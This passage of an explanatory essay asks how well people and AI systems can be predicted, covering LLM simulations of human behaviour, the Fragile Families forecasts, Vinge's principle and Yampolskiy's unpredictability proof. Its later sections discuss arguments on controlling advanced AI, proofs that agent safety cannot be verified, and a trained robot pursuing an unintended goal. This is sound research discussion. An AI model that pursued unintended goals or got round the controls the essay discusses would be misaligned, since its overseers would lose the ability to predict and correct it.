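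These scores are easier to read as probabilities. A score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.44), or 64%. The table converts the scores from this test and three harder ones, in which the experiment itself was new to Centaur:

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| New cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
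| Third slot machine added | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | none |

The new cover story replaced spaceships with magic carpets but kept the structure of the task. With three slot machines, random guessing would give each choice a probability of 33%, so the specialised model did little better than chance. Training had included other kinds of reasoning problem but no logical ones. Binz and colleagues saw no sensible way to build a specialised model for comparison.

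Centaur's lead is consistent, but even on familiar experiments its predictions leave a lot of uncertainty about the next choice. It also seems to have learned something particular to people. In one set of economic games, participants had to predict the moves of either a human or an artificial player with matching statistics. In their place, Centaur correctly predicted 64% of the human moves and 35% of the artificial ones. The original participants also predicted the human moves better. This fits Stich's view that we predict others by relying on their similarity to us.

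#### Does Centaur follow the task?

Critics say that Centaur may exploit patterns in people's answers without following the task. The model receives a participant's earlier choices, so if someone has pressed the left button nine times in a row, it could do well by predicting "left" again, whatever the instructions were. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that anyone judging a fine-tuned model by its predictions must examine its training data carefully. It also questions whether matching people's behaviour is a sign of matching their mental processes. Dennett's robots Ruth and Sally behave alike but work differently inside, which is a reason to share that doubt.

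Removing the earlier answers is one way to test the objection. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) did this with nine published studies of programmers reading code, a subject far from Centaur's training. With full information, Centaur predicted the programmers' answers better than Llama in seven of the nine studies. Its overall lead was small, about 0.17 standard deviations.

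Removing earlier answers increased that lead to 0.43 because Llama had depended on them more, so the lead didn't come from copying those answers. Removing the task description or the code reduced it to about 0.13, which suggests that Centaur used the task information better than Llama did.

A further test partly supports the critics. When Lehmen and colleagues removed the description, the code and the earlier answers all at once, Centaur's lead increased sharply. They suggest that it had learned what answers in experiments usually look like, such as a single character. Part of its advantage over Llama therefore comes from having learned the answer format. It remains unclear how far Centaur follows instructions in the original 160 experiments.

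### Average effects

A single choice by one participant depends partly on mood, attention and luck. Averaging over thousands of participants cancels much of this variation, by the law of large numbers, and leaves the effect of whatever the experimenter changed.

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether a language model could forecast the effects of experimental treatments in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate how varied Americans would answer in each version of an experiment, and used the difference between the average answers as the predicted effect. These predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters.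 The final version, led by Ashwini Ashokkumar and published in Nature in July 2026, covers the same number of experiments and almost 120,000 participants.

*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) reports that the correlation was similarly high for unpublished studies that could not have been in GPT-4's training data, which suggests that GPT-4 did not do well merely by repeating results it was trained on.

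Forecasts can correlate highly with results and still be the wrong size. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points, forecasts of 2, 4 and 6 points correlate perfectly with the results. The economist Steve Bickley says that GPT-4 overestimated effects by roughly a factor of two, and that combining its forecasts with human ones was more accurate than using either alone. Human forecasters overestimate effects too, according to taz's *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?*, a German newspaper report on the study. A consistent twofold overestimate is fairly easy to correct, because a forecaster can halve every prediction.

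Forecasts of how an effect differs between groups, such as whether a message persuades women more than men, are harder to correct. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* reports low correlations for such differences by gender and ethnicity. *The AI interviewer* describes a separate project in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. Part of the difficulty is that experiments measure these differences less precisely. With 1,000 participants, a simple experiment compares two groups of 500. Comparing the effect on women with the effect on men divides the same people into four groups of 250, which doubles the sampling error.

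Accuracy also fell outside surveys. According to taz, GPT-4 did much worse on 15 very large studies involving field experiments, although expert forecasters did no better. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy in predicting the outcomes of 276 field experiments, with lower accuracy on those involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. These experiments are a weaker test than the unpublished surveys because they came from well-known economics publications, so some results may have been in the model's training data.

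Average effects are not always stable enough to serve as laws, either. About half of the social science findings in a large replication project held up when retested (Dolan, 2026, *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested*). Success rates were similar in economics, education, business, sociology and political science. A forecaster who took every published effect at face value would often be wrong, whichever model she used.

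#### From the average to the person

Predicting a group's average is different from predicting an individual member. Revista Bula's *IA já consegue prever o que você vai curtir nas redes*, an article in a Brazilian magazine, describes a 2026 study in which 27 AI models predicted how 1,511 Serbian adults would react to simulated social media posts. The models received profiles of each person and were right 70.7% of the time on average. Always guessing the most common reaction would have been right about 79.3% of the time.

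The researchers then had the models predict only whether each person would like or dislike a post. The best models were right about 67% of the time, slightly less often than if they had always answered "like", but they identified some of the dislikes. When the researchers counted accuracy on likes and dislikes equally, the models scored about 65.5%, where chance is 50%. Their predictions therefore reflected some information about individuals, but not much, and longer profiles hardly helped. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) similarly reports that "digital twins", AI copies of particular people, do not yet reproduce those people's views.

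### The Fragile Families Challenge

The best-known test of whether researchers can predict individual lives used a study of families with children born in large American cities between 1998 and 2000. Interviewers collected data at birth and at ages one, three, five and nine. The sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues gave these data to 160 teams and asked them to predict six outcomes at age fifteen. They describe the results in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020).

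The six outcomes were the child's average grades, the child's "grit" (perseverance), the household's material hardship, whether the household had been evicted, whether the child's main carer had lost a job, and whether the carer had done job training. Teams had about 12,000 facts about each family. They could see the outcomes for 2,121 families, and the organisers withheld the outcomes for 1,591 others to score the final predictions.

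For grades, the best model's R² on those held-out families was 0.19. Its squared error was 19% lower than the error from predicting the average grade for every child, so its typical error was only 10% smaller. Results for the other five outcomes were also poor. The best models were only slightly more accurate than a simple regression on four variables that an expert had chosen.

An R² of 0.19 is clearly better than predicting the average, but thousands of additional facts improved little on the four-variable benchmark. The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* describes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein as saying that the models did only slightly better than chance, but that comparison applies to the benchmark, not to chance.

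A useless forecast of a rare event can look accurate. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* notes that eviction affected 6% of households in the training data. A forecast that no family would be evicted would be right about 94% of the time but would not help an agency find the families at risk.

#### Hundreds of other outcomes

Six outcomes might have been an unlucky selection, so Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, predicted 484 outcomes at age fifteen from the same study. They used half of the families and up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the model they selected did no better than predicting the average.

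The selected models improved R² by a median of 0.01 over a regression on a single variable. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, the median improvement was only 0.06.

A few outcomes were much easier to predict. The R² was 0.63 for whether the carer was married to the child's other parent, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. The most successful forecasts in the study depended on things that change slowly, and several were of physical traits rather than behaviour. Marital status and income often stay the same for years, and height at fifteen depends heavily on height at nine. The child's sex and height percentile at nine were enough to predict measured height as well as the best model did.

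Averaging helped here too. Some outcomes were scales that combined several questions, such as a measure of material hardship based on 11 items including hunger, eviction and unpaid bills. Their median R² was 0.06, compared with 0.02 for other outcomes. The difference is small because averaging a family's answers removes only the noise in individual questions, not the effect of an event that changes all of the answers together, such as a parent losing a job.

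### What happens between the measurement and the outcome

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the forecasts had failed (*The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, 2023). One girl, whom they call Bella, had a happy childhood and parents with steady jobs. Then her father died, and she later dropped out of school. A boy, Charles, did well while attending an online school from the family dining room, but in the term the survey covered, he worked in the basement and played video games. The best model had predicted an average grade of 3.15 out of 4, but he got 1.75. His mother moved him back upstairs and his grades recovered.

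These events had not yet happened when the children were nine, so nobody could have recorded them then. The researchers deliberately chose many families whose results were far from the forecast, so the interviews show how predictions can fail but not how often each cause is responsible.

Lundberg and colleagues divide the expected squared error into two parts. *Irreducible error* comes from differences between people who look identical in the data. *Learning error* comes from misestimating the true average outcome for people who share the same recorded characteristics. Recording more facts about each person can reduce irreducible error but increase learning error. With 12,942 yes-or-no facts, there are 2^12,942 possible combinations, and 2,121 families can cover almost none of them. Data on more families would reduce learning error, but not the irreducible error caused by events such as an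 unforeseen death in the family.

They expect forecasts to do better over very short periods, such as a day, or when an earlier value of the outcome predicts the later one well. The lift to the airport is forecast only a night ahead, which leaves little time for a death, a new job or a quarrel to intervene, and the friend can correct for smaller disturbances such as a closed road.

#### Asking people what they intend

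Births are a useful intermediate case because people often plan whether to have children, but biology adds chance. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a contest in which 147 researchers predicted which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. Some models used government records on about four million people. Others used survey answers from fewer than a thousand people, including whether and when they wanted children.

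The contest scored models by F1, which combines the share of predicted births that happened with the share of actual births that the model predicted, and has a maximum of 1. A model using basic demographic facts from the survey, such as age and partnership, scored 0.25. A model using only people's stated intentions scored 0.64, and the best survey model scored 0.76. The best model using government records scored 0.59. Births were more common in the survey group, which inflates the survey model's score, but that model also made smaller errors when the researchers compared the two on the same people.

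This is good evidence that beliefs and desires help predict what people do. One question about what people wanted was more useful than most other facts about them, and two leading survey models did much worse when the researchers retrained them without it. Still, the best survey model missed about a third of the people who had a child.

Some of the remaining error comes from chance in conception, pregnancy and contraception. Sivak and colleagues simulated these processes and estimated that no model using the survey could score above roughly 0.86 to 0.94 on average, depending on how many births result from failed contraception. The best model scored well below this limit, so better data or methods might help, though other sources of chance could account for part of the gap.

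### What could a physical prediction of the brain add?

Where psychology fails to predict individuals, researchers are still far from being able to do better by measuring the brain, as AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) describes. They can write equations for the voltage of a single neuron, but they know little about which neurons in a human brain connect to each other or how they affect one another. An electrode on the scalp picks up the combined activity of millions of neurons.

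Better instruments might not extend the forecast far. Researchers disagree about whether normal brain activity, as these electrodes record it, is chaotic. During epileptic seizures it clearly is, and errors double every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, though this rate may not apply to a healthy brain making plans. At that rate, a measurement error one millionth the size of the largest tolerable error would reach that limit in 6 to 10 seconds, whereas a short conversation gave the traveller a forecast for tomorrow morning.

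A brain measurement would also miss most of what made the Fragile Families forecasts inaccurate. Even a complete record of Bella's brain at nine would not have shown that her father was going to die. A forecast based on physics would have to include him too, along with everyone and everything else that might affect the family over the next six years.

Brain recordings are more useful for forecasting coarser events, such as seizures. In some patients, errors in predicting the brain's electrical signal start to grow more slowly on average minutes before a seizure. A doctor could use that change as a warning without predicting what any single neuron will do.

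## Can we predict what a smarter agent will achieve without predicting what it will do?

The traveller's friend arrives, and they set off for the airport through a city the traveller doesn't know. At each junction she doesn't know whether her friend will turn left, turn right or go straight on, but she is almost certain that they will reach the airport. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has written widely on intelligence and the risks of advanced AI, uses this journey in his essay *Belief in Intelligence* as an example of predicting the result of a process without predicting any of the steps.

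Most shortcuts in prediction also work for the intermediate steps. Suppose a coin lies heads up on a table and turns over once a minute. We know that it will show heads after 100 minutes without imagining 100 turns, and we can use the same rule to work out what it will show after 37 minutes. The traveller can predict only the destination from her rule. She doesn't even need to know where her friend starts, because she would be just as confident if her friend lived on the other side of the city and took a completely different route.

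### What the forecast requires

Yudkowsky's other example is Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, playing a weaker grandmaster called Mr G. An amateur trying to guess the next move can only pick the one that looks best to her, so in any given position she would guess the same move for either player. Her belief that Kasparov is better doesn't change these guesses, but it does lead her to expect the game to end in one of the many positions in which he has won. This forecast leaves almost everything else about the final board open, but a draw or a win for Mr G would count against it.

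A forecast of this kind depends on the agent's goal, its competence, and whether it can reach the goal in its environment. If someone has bribed Kasparov to lose, his skill makes a loss more likely, because he will know how to throw the game without being obvious.

The agent's competence doesn't have to be perfect for us to predict what it will achieve. *Generalisation isn't actually that important* describes a chess position in which an engine recommended a line as winning, although the extra material led only to a draw. Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, has blind spots of this kind and still beats any human easily. Likewise, the traveller needs to believe only that her friend knows the city well enough to get there, even if not by the shortest route. She can believe this without knowing any of the streets herself.

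More intelligence doesn't help if the goal is out of reach. As Yudkowsky notes in *Superintelligent*, even a superintelligence couldn't win at noughts and crosses against a human who plays correctly, if both follow the rules. Likewise, an excellent driver will miss the flight if floodwater has cut every road to the airport.

The traveller may be wrong about any of these conditions. If she gives each a 98% chance of holding, given that the others do, she should be about 94% confident of arriving. Her forecast of the route is far worse, because three options at each of 20 junctions allow about 3.5 billion possible sequences of turns.

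### Vinge's principle and rich domains

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge submitted a story about a greater-than-human intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author would have to be as clever as such a character to write down what it would think.

*Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, states that less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. If you could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in 1997, you could make those moves yourself and play at least as well. Deep Blue's programmers therefore had to give up the ability to foresee its moves unaided, but they still knew it would try to win.

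*Vingean uncertainty* means being unsure what a smarter agent will do while being confident of the result its actions will bring about. According to Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, as an agent becomes more capable, we become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the final outcome.

The principle applies only in a *rich domain*, which *Rich domain* defines by two conditions. The strategies must be too numerous and too irregular for us to search for all of the best ones, and the known rules must not let us easily set absolute limits on what could happen. AISafety.info's *What is Vinge's principle?* requires only one of the two, so it counts chess as rich even though the rules of chess do set limits (a bishop that starts on a white square can never reach a black one). The looser definition is enough for forecasts of exact moves, because we can't predict the best move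 if we can't find it. The second condition matters more for forecasts of results. For example, someone predicting the winner of a real tournament can't rule out that a player will bribe the opponent.

Noughts and crosses isn't rich, because most adults can learn to play it perfectly. If the first player takes a corner, the second player must take the centre to avoid a forced loss. Anyone who knows this can predict exactly how a superintelligence would reply. But all nine opening moves lead to a draw between perfect players, so we can predict that a superintelligence will draw against a perfect opponent but not which square it will take first.

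Vinge's principle still leaves room for partial predictions in rich domains. In *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), Yudkowsky describes himself as a very weak chess player who can still predict that Kasparov is more likely to open by advancing his king's pawn than his king's knight's pawn, and that Kasparov won't allow an immediate checkmate if he can avoid it. Yudkowsky adds that predicting every move would take more than matching Kasparov's skill, because the predictor would also have to foresee Kasparov's mistakes. A weak player's moves can be just as hard to guess, so unpredictability alone isn't a sign of intelligence.

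### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

An observer can know something about where a player's moves will lead even if she can't predict the moves. Arbital explains this by comparing Deep Blue with an imaginary player called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the probabilities the observer would assign to Deep Blue's possible moves.

Suppose the observer thinks that exactly one of three moves is best, and gives a chance of 0.5 to a, 0.3 to b and 0.2 to c. Suppose also that Deep Blue always finds the best move, which the real program did not. She then expects Deep Blue to play a with a probability of 0.5, b with 0.3 and c with 0.2. She expects exactly the same of RandomBlue, because it draws its moves from those odds. No forecast of the next move can tell the two apart, but the quality of their moves is very different:

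| Move played | How often each player makes it | Chance it is best, if Deep Blue plays it | Chance it is best, if RandomBlue plays it |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| b | 30% | 100% | 30% |
| c | 20% | 100% | 20% |

RandomBlue finds the best move only when its random draw happens to match it, which has a probability of

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38

If ten positions in a row are like this one, and the observer's uncertainty in each is independent of the others, RandomBlue's chance of finding the best move every time is 0.38¹⁰, or about 6 in 100,000. Deep Blue is certain to do so. The observer herself would do better than RandomBlue by always playing the move she thinks most likely to be best. She is right half the time, so her chance of finding all ten is about 98 in 100,000. In 2008 Yudkowsky described an earlier version of the example, a random player built from his own guesses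 about Kasparov's moves, and wrote that he could easily beat it, while the real Kasparov would crush him.

The two players differ in whether a move's quality affects their choice. Deep Blue plays c only when c is the best move, while RandomBlue plays it 20% of the time however good it is.

An unexpected move should therefore change the observer's forecast in opposite directions for the two players. Suppose she is sure that an ordinary move would give a strong player a 60% chance of winning. She thinks the alternative, a queen sacrifice, has a 20% chance of being brilliant, which would give the player a 90% chance of winning, and an 80% chance of being a blunder, which would give only 10%. Before either player moves, she gives each a 20% chance of sacrificing the queen. If Deep Blue does so, she concludes that the sacrifice is brilliant, and her estimate of its chance of winning rises from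 66% to 90%. If RandomBlue does so, she learns nothing about whether the sacrifice is good, and her estimate falls from about 53% to 26%.

This depends on the observer having limited computing power. If she could follow every line of play to its end, she would know which move was best. Her odds would be 1, 0 and 0, and RandomBlue would play perfectly too. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes a related point about standard decision theory, which assumes that reasoners know everything that follows from what they know. For such a reasoner, knowing that an agent will act rationally means knowing its exact policy. Vingean uncertainty therefore supports only the modest form of the thesis.

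### Elo ratings

Chess players have a way of measuring how well results can be forecast without forecasting moves. Each player has an *Elo rating*, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, which rises after better results than expected and falls after worse ones. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the formula for her expected score per game is

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

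where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. A 400-point lead gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. With a 200-point lead the expected score is 0.76, and with an 800-point lead it is 0.99.

The formula turns the amateur's belief about Kasparov and Mr G into a number. If Kasparov's rating is 200 points higher, she should expect him to score about 76 points in 100 games. She doesn't have to understand any of those games, and the two men need never have played each other.

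An expected score of 0.91 counts each draw as half a win, so the chance of winning may be lower than 91%. The stronger player could win 91 games in 100 and lose nine, or win 82 and draw 18. The formula needs the same conditions as the airport forecast. It works because players usually try to win, and it would be badly misleading for a fixed match. Skill must also affect the result. A superintelligence could never gain a 400-point lead over competent adults at noughts and crosses, because every game would be a draw.

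Elo ratings show that a forecaster can usefully predict players' results from measurements of their competence, even without being able to predict their moves. But the ratings are calculated from past results, so their success doesn't show that anyone can forecast a new agent's results from its design.

### Coins and pinball machines

A process can have unpredictable steps and a predictable outcome without being intelligent. We can't predict how a pinball will bounce, but it will end up in the hole at the bottom. If we flip a fair coin a million times, about half the flips will land heads, though we can't predict any single one. One reader of *Expected Creative Surprises* raised a similar objection about chess. If your opponent picks legal moves at random, you can't guess the next move, but you can predict that you will win, and each surprising blunder makes you more confident.

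These examples show that the pattern alone is not evidence of a capable agent. But the forecasts rest on different information. If we know the odds for each coin flip, and that the flips are independent, we can calculate the likely total. We can predict where the ball will end up in a simplified pinball machine the same way, from the odds of each bounce. The observer can't predict who will win from her odds for each of Deep Blue's moves, because she assigns the same odds to RandomBlue's moves. She has to know that Deep Blue chooses its moves for their effect on the result.

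Likewise, a driver who chose each turn at random, using the odds the traveller gives for the friend's turns, would almost never reach the airport.

An agent still reaches its goal when the starting point or the obstacles change. If the city closes a bridge, the friend takes another one, whereas a pinball comes to rest against a barrier placed in front of the hole. Changing only the starting point is a weaker test, because a marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom wherever it starts. A better test is an obstacle that the agent can get past only by first moving away from its goal. The friend may drive away from the airport to reach the motorway, and a chess player may give up a queen to win, but a marble won't climb out of a bowl to reach a lower point outside it.

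This is a difference of degree. The controller in the heated room can compensate for changes in the weather, but it can't shut a window that someone has left open. A person who wanted the room warm would do both. The more kinds of obstacles an agent can handle, the less a forecaster needs to know about them to predict the outcome.

### Yampolskiy's proof

Some researchers draw a much more pessimistic conclusion from Vinge's principle. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions an intelligent system will take, even if we know its final goals. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, offers a proof by contradiction that any superintelligence is unpredictable in this sense:

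1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. The person can then make the same decisions.
3. This makes the person as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

His later paper *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats the proof.

Step 3 applies only in a rich domain. Someone who predicts a superintelligence's replies at noughts and crosses can play as well as it does, but this is no contradiction, because a person can be its equal at that game. The person must also predict all the decisions, or at least the difficult ones. An amateur can correctly predict that Kasparov will recapture a piece without being able to play at a grandmaster's level.

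Step 2 raises the question of what counts as predicting. A reader of Arbital's entry on Vinge's principle asked whether someone could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by working through its calculations on paper. In principle they could, but Deep Blue examined roughly 200 million positions a second. At one position a minute, a person would need about 380 years to reproduce one second of its search. Running a second copy of the program on equally fast hardware would give the same moves much sooner, as long as the program used no randomness and its timing didn't affect its choices. So the proof applies to people who rely on their own reasoning, and it doesn't rule out learning what a program will do by running it.

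Yampolskiy says that statistical forecasts can still beat chance, and that we can typically predict a system's overall behaviour without knowing the intermediate steps. He cites Israeli and Goldenfeld's coarse-grained cellular automata as an example. He writes that Deep Blue's developers could predict only that it would try to win, and it did win.

Yampolskiy nevertheless concludes that unpredictability will forever rule out 100% safe AI. This doesn't follow from unpredictability alone, because not knowing which road a driver will take doesn't make any of the roads dangerous. He also argues that most of the possible ways of reaching a desirable state are undesirable and unsafe. The friend could speed past a school on the way to the airport, for example, and a forecast of only the arrival wouldn't include that. But the traveller can predict that her friend won't do this, because her friend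 doesn't want to hurt anyone. Whether unknown steps are dangerous therefore depends largely on what else the agent wants.

A strong chess program's win over an amateur is easy to predict, even though the enormous number of possible games makes the moves hard to foresee. Chess is therefore an awkward example for a Scientific American article, based on a paper in *AI & Society*, that compares AI alignment to chess and argues that the scale of the problem makes alignment "a fool's errand".

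### A worse model of the world

In 2023, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who posts on the forum LessWrong as max he ho, gave a version of the argument that doesn't depend on a sharp line between human and superhuman intelligence. An intelligent agent needs a good model of its environment to act well in many different situations, and more intelligent agents generally have better models. An agent uses its model to choose its actions, so a predictor has to account for that model. A less intelligent predictor has a worse model and can't reproduce the better one, so its predictions get worse as the gap grows.

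The essay argues that a weaker predictor is unlikely in practice to have a faster or simpler method that makes up for its worse model, because the training that makes an agent more intelligent also tends to make it efficient.

The argument is convincing for exact actions in rich domains. If the friend knows about a roadworks diversion and the traveller doesn't, the traveller will predict the wrong turn but may still predict the arrival correctly.

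Suppose two roads lead to the airport, and each morning an accident blocks one of them, with equal probability. A driver who never checks the traffic always takes the northern road. Her passenger can predict the route with certainty, but they are late half the time. A better-informed driver checks the traffic and takes whichever road is clear. Her passenger has only an even chance of guessing the route but knows they will arrive on time. Checking the traffic has moved the uncertainty from the arrival to the route, much as the controller in the heated room moved it from the temperature to the gas bill.

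#### A medical AI with new patients

This exchange works only if the agent's model is right for the situation it faces. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study what an observer can predict about a competent agent in a new environment when she knows its goal and has watched it in an old one. They call the agent *weakly predictable* if she can rule out at least one of its possible decisions, and *strongly predictable* if she can rule out all but one.

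In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. It has learned exactly how well each one works for its usual patients. It then meets patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a set level. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of how the disease works that agree on everything the AI has done and seen so far. With the new patients, they recommend different treatments:

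| If this model is true | Good results from treatment 0 | Good results from treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 20% | 80% |
| Second model | 80% | 40% |

An observer who doesn't know which model the AI has learned can't rule out either treatment, so the AI isn't even weakly predictable here. But if the AI's model is the true one, patients do well 80% of the time in both cases, so the observer can forecast the result without knowing the treatment.

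That forecast fails if the AI has learned the wrong model. If the AI relies on the second model when the first is true, it will choose treatment 0, and only 20% of patients will do well. If it relies on the first model when the second is true, 40% will do well. An observer can't detect the error from the AI's success with its usual patients, because both models fit that record perfectly. To forecast the result, the observer needs evidence that the AI is competent with the new patients too.

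In this example, the observer could understand both models perfectly and still not know which one the AI was using, so her difficulty doesn't come from being less intelligent than the AI.

### Arguments about results

Other arguments do apply to results. In an essay for a 2023 contest on AI risk, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider whether anyone could predict that an AI's actions will lead to a chosen set of outcomes, such as those in which humanity survives. Their *self-prediction argument* starts from the idea that no intelligent system can be certain what it will decide before it has weighed the reasons. If someone found a fairly simple method for predicting whether an AI's decisions would be safe, a sufficiently intelligent AI could apply the method to itself and know the result of its deliberation in advance. They argue that this is impossible, so no such method can exist.

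They accept that the argument doesn't cover forecasts that give only probabilities. A person can be fairly confident, without thinking it over, that he won't have ice cream for dinner. The traveller's forecast was of this kind, so the argument doesn't apply to it. A later, shorter essay on the same ideas, *Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, describes the self-prediction argument as based on intuition and inessential to the main point.

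Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are uneasy about probabilities for two reasons. When human survival is at stake, they want forecasts with proven error margins, and they know of no reliable way to get them for generally intelligent systems. They also cite a theorem in control theory, which they take to mean that a controller must have the same structure as the system it controls. If so, a machine that could keep an advanced AI under control would be about as complex as the AI, and perhaps as dangerous. The heated room is a reason to doubt this reading, because its controller works without a model of the weather.

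*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that no algorithm can predict, for every AI agent, whether it is safe. The proof covers agents that combine a language model with a computer on which the model can run programs. One such agent runs a harmless program first and then, if that program ever finishes, runs a dangerous one. This agent is safe only if the first program runs forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

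In another proof, Franco and Gershenson take any algorithm meant to predict whether agents are safe and build an agent that runs the algorithm on itself. If the algorithm predicts danger, the agent does something harmless, and if it predicts safety, the agent does something dangerous, so either prediction is wrong. Limiting the agent's memory and running time makes the problem solvable in principle, but they show that it belongs to a class of problems for which no known method stays fast as the problem grows.

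This result concerns a coarse outcome, whether an agent will ever run a dangerous program, but it has little to do with intelligence. The agent in the first proof follows two fixed instructions and would be no harder to predict if it were cleverer. The proof also concerns a method that works for all agents, while a forecaster usually wants to know about one. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make this point about an earlier proof of the same kind, noting that no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary program will behave like a calculator, yet engineers build reliable calculators. They add that a calculator can't run arbitrary programs, while a highly intelligent agent probably can, so the agent's designers would have to show that its safety doesn't depend on programs whose behaviour nobody can predict.

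### The goal is also a prediction

The traveller knows what her friend wants, and everyone knows that a chess player wants to win. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's main objection is that it may be much harder to know what an advanced AI wants. They agree that nobody has to predict the next move of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, to know that it will bring the program closer to winning. But anyone who says that an AI is safe because its goals match ours has already predicted what it will try to do. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that solving the alignment problem depends on solving this "prediction problem" first.

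Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider three ways someone might know an AI's goals. If a goal is just a summary of how a system tends to behave, as when we say that rabbits like carrots because they eat them, we have to predict the behaviour to know the goal. If training produces the goal, it may not be the one the trainers intended. They give the example of a robot that learns to find a red square in a maze. Its trainers think it wants to solve mazes, but once it has access to red paint, it starts painting the floor. If engineers could write the goal directly into the system, the problem would be solved, but Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum regard this as a fantasy for the kind of AI companies are building.

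These are reasons to doubt that we know an AI's goals, but they don't show that greater intelligence makes goals impossible to know. Hellrigel-Holderbaum's other essay comes closer to claiming this. It argues that an agent's *value function* becomes harder to predict as the agent's model improves. In reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding it, a value function estimates the future reward the agent can expect from a given situation. This estimate depends on the agent's model. A beginner can't judge a complicated chess position as Kasparov would, but still knows that Kasparov wants to win. Because the essay treats "goal" and "value function" as nearly the same thing, it makes goals seem harder to predict than its argument shows.

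This objection does not affect another point in that essay, which is that the more capable an agent is, the more accurately we have to know its goal, because it will be better at achieving whatever it is aiming for. Suppose the city has two airports and the friend has misheard which one the flight leaves from. If she drives well, they will reach the wrong airport early, whereas if she drives badly, they may still be close enough to turn back when the traveller notices the mistake.

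## Do AI models become more predictable as they become more capable?

The chess games and the drive to the airport suggest that people can forecast a capable agent's results better than its moves. Researchers can test something similar on language models by asking weak and strong models the same questions many times and comparing the answers. Two studies from 2026 seem to give opposite results. In one, the stronger a model was, the better an observer could predict some of its answers from others. In the other, larger models made fewer mistakes, but on the hardest questions, inconsistency between attempts tended to account for a larger share of their error. Two more studies from the same year tested how well people can predict complex algorithms and how well models can predict themselves.

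### One belief behind sixteen answers

If a doctor thinks a patient has a 10% chance of kidney disease, a colleague who knows this can predict that she will refuse an even bet that the patient has it. He can also predict that she will order a test if missing a case would be 19 times as bad as testing a healthy person. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tests whether an observer can predict language models in the same way. Dennett thought that being predictable in this way is roughly what it takes for a system to have beliefs.

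Nine models read 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, they read the records of real patients and judged whether each had chronic kidney disease. In the second, they read transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf. In the third, they read descriptions of survey experiments and judged which of two conditions would produce the higher average answer.

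Each model gave 16 answers about every case, each to a separate prompt. Three were judgements of probability, given as a number, on a verbal scale and as a choice between ranges. The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions. One was a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 covered four cut-off probabilities, from 5% to 33%, and put each in three ways. For a cut-off of 10%, the model had to decide whether to:

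- screen the patient, if the instruction is to screen anyone with at least a 10% chance of disease
- accept a bet that gains nine points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise
- screen the patient, if missing a case costs nine times as much as an unnecessary test

To do well on average, a model should answer yes to all three if it estimates the chance of disease at above 10%, and no to all three if its estimate is lower.

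Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers about a case. They interpret z as the model's degree of belief. Statisticians call a quantity like this, which they can only infer from its effects, a *latent variable*. The chance that the model says yes to a particular decision depends on z as follows:

logit(chance of yes) = α + β logit(z), with β > 0

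Here logit(p) means ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. Each decision has its own α and β. Together they determine the belief at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no, and β determines how sharply its answer switches from no to yes around that point. If the switching point is 10% and the model's belief is 20%, the model will say yes 69% of the time when β is 1 and 98% of the time when β is 5.

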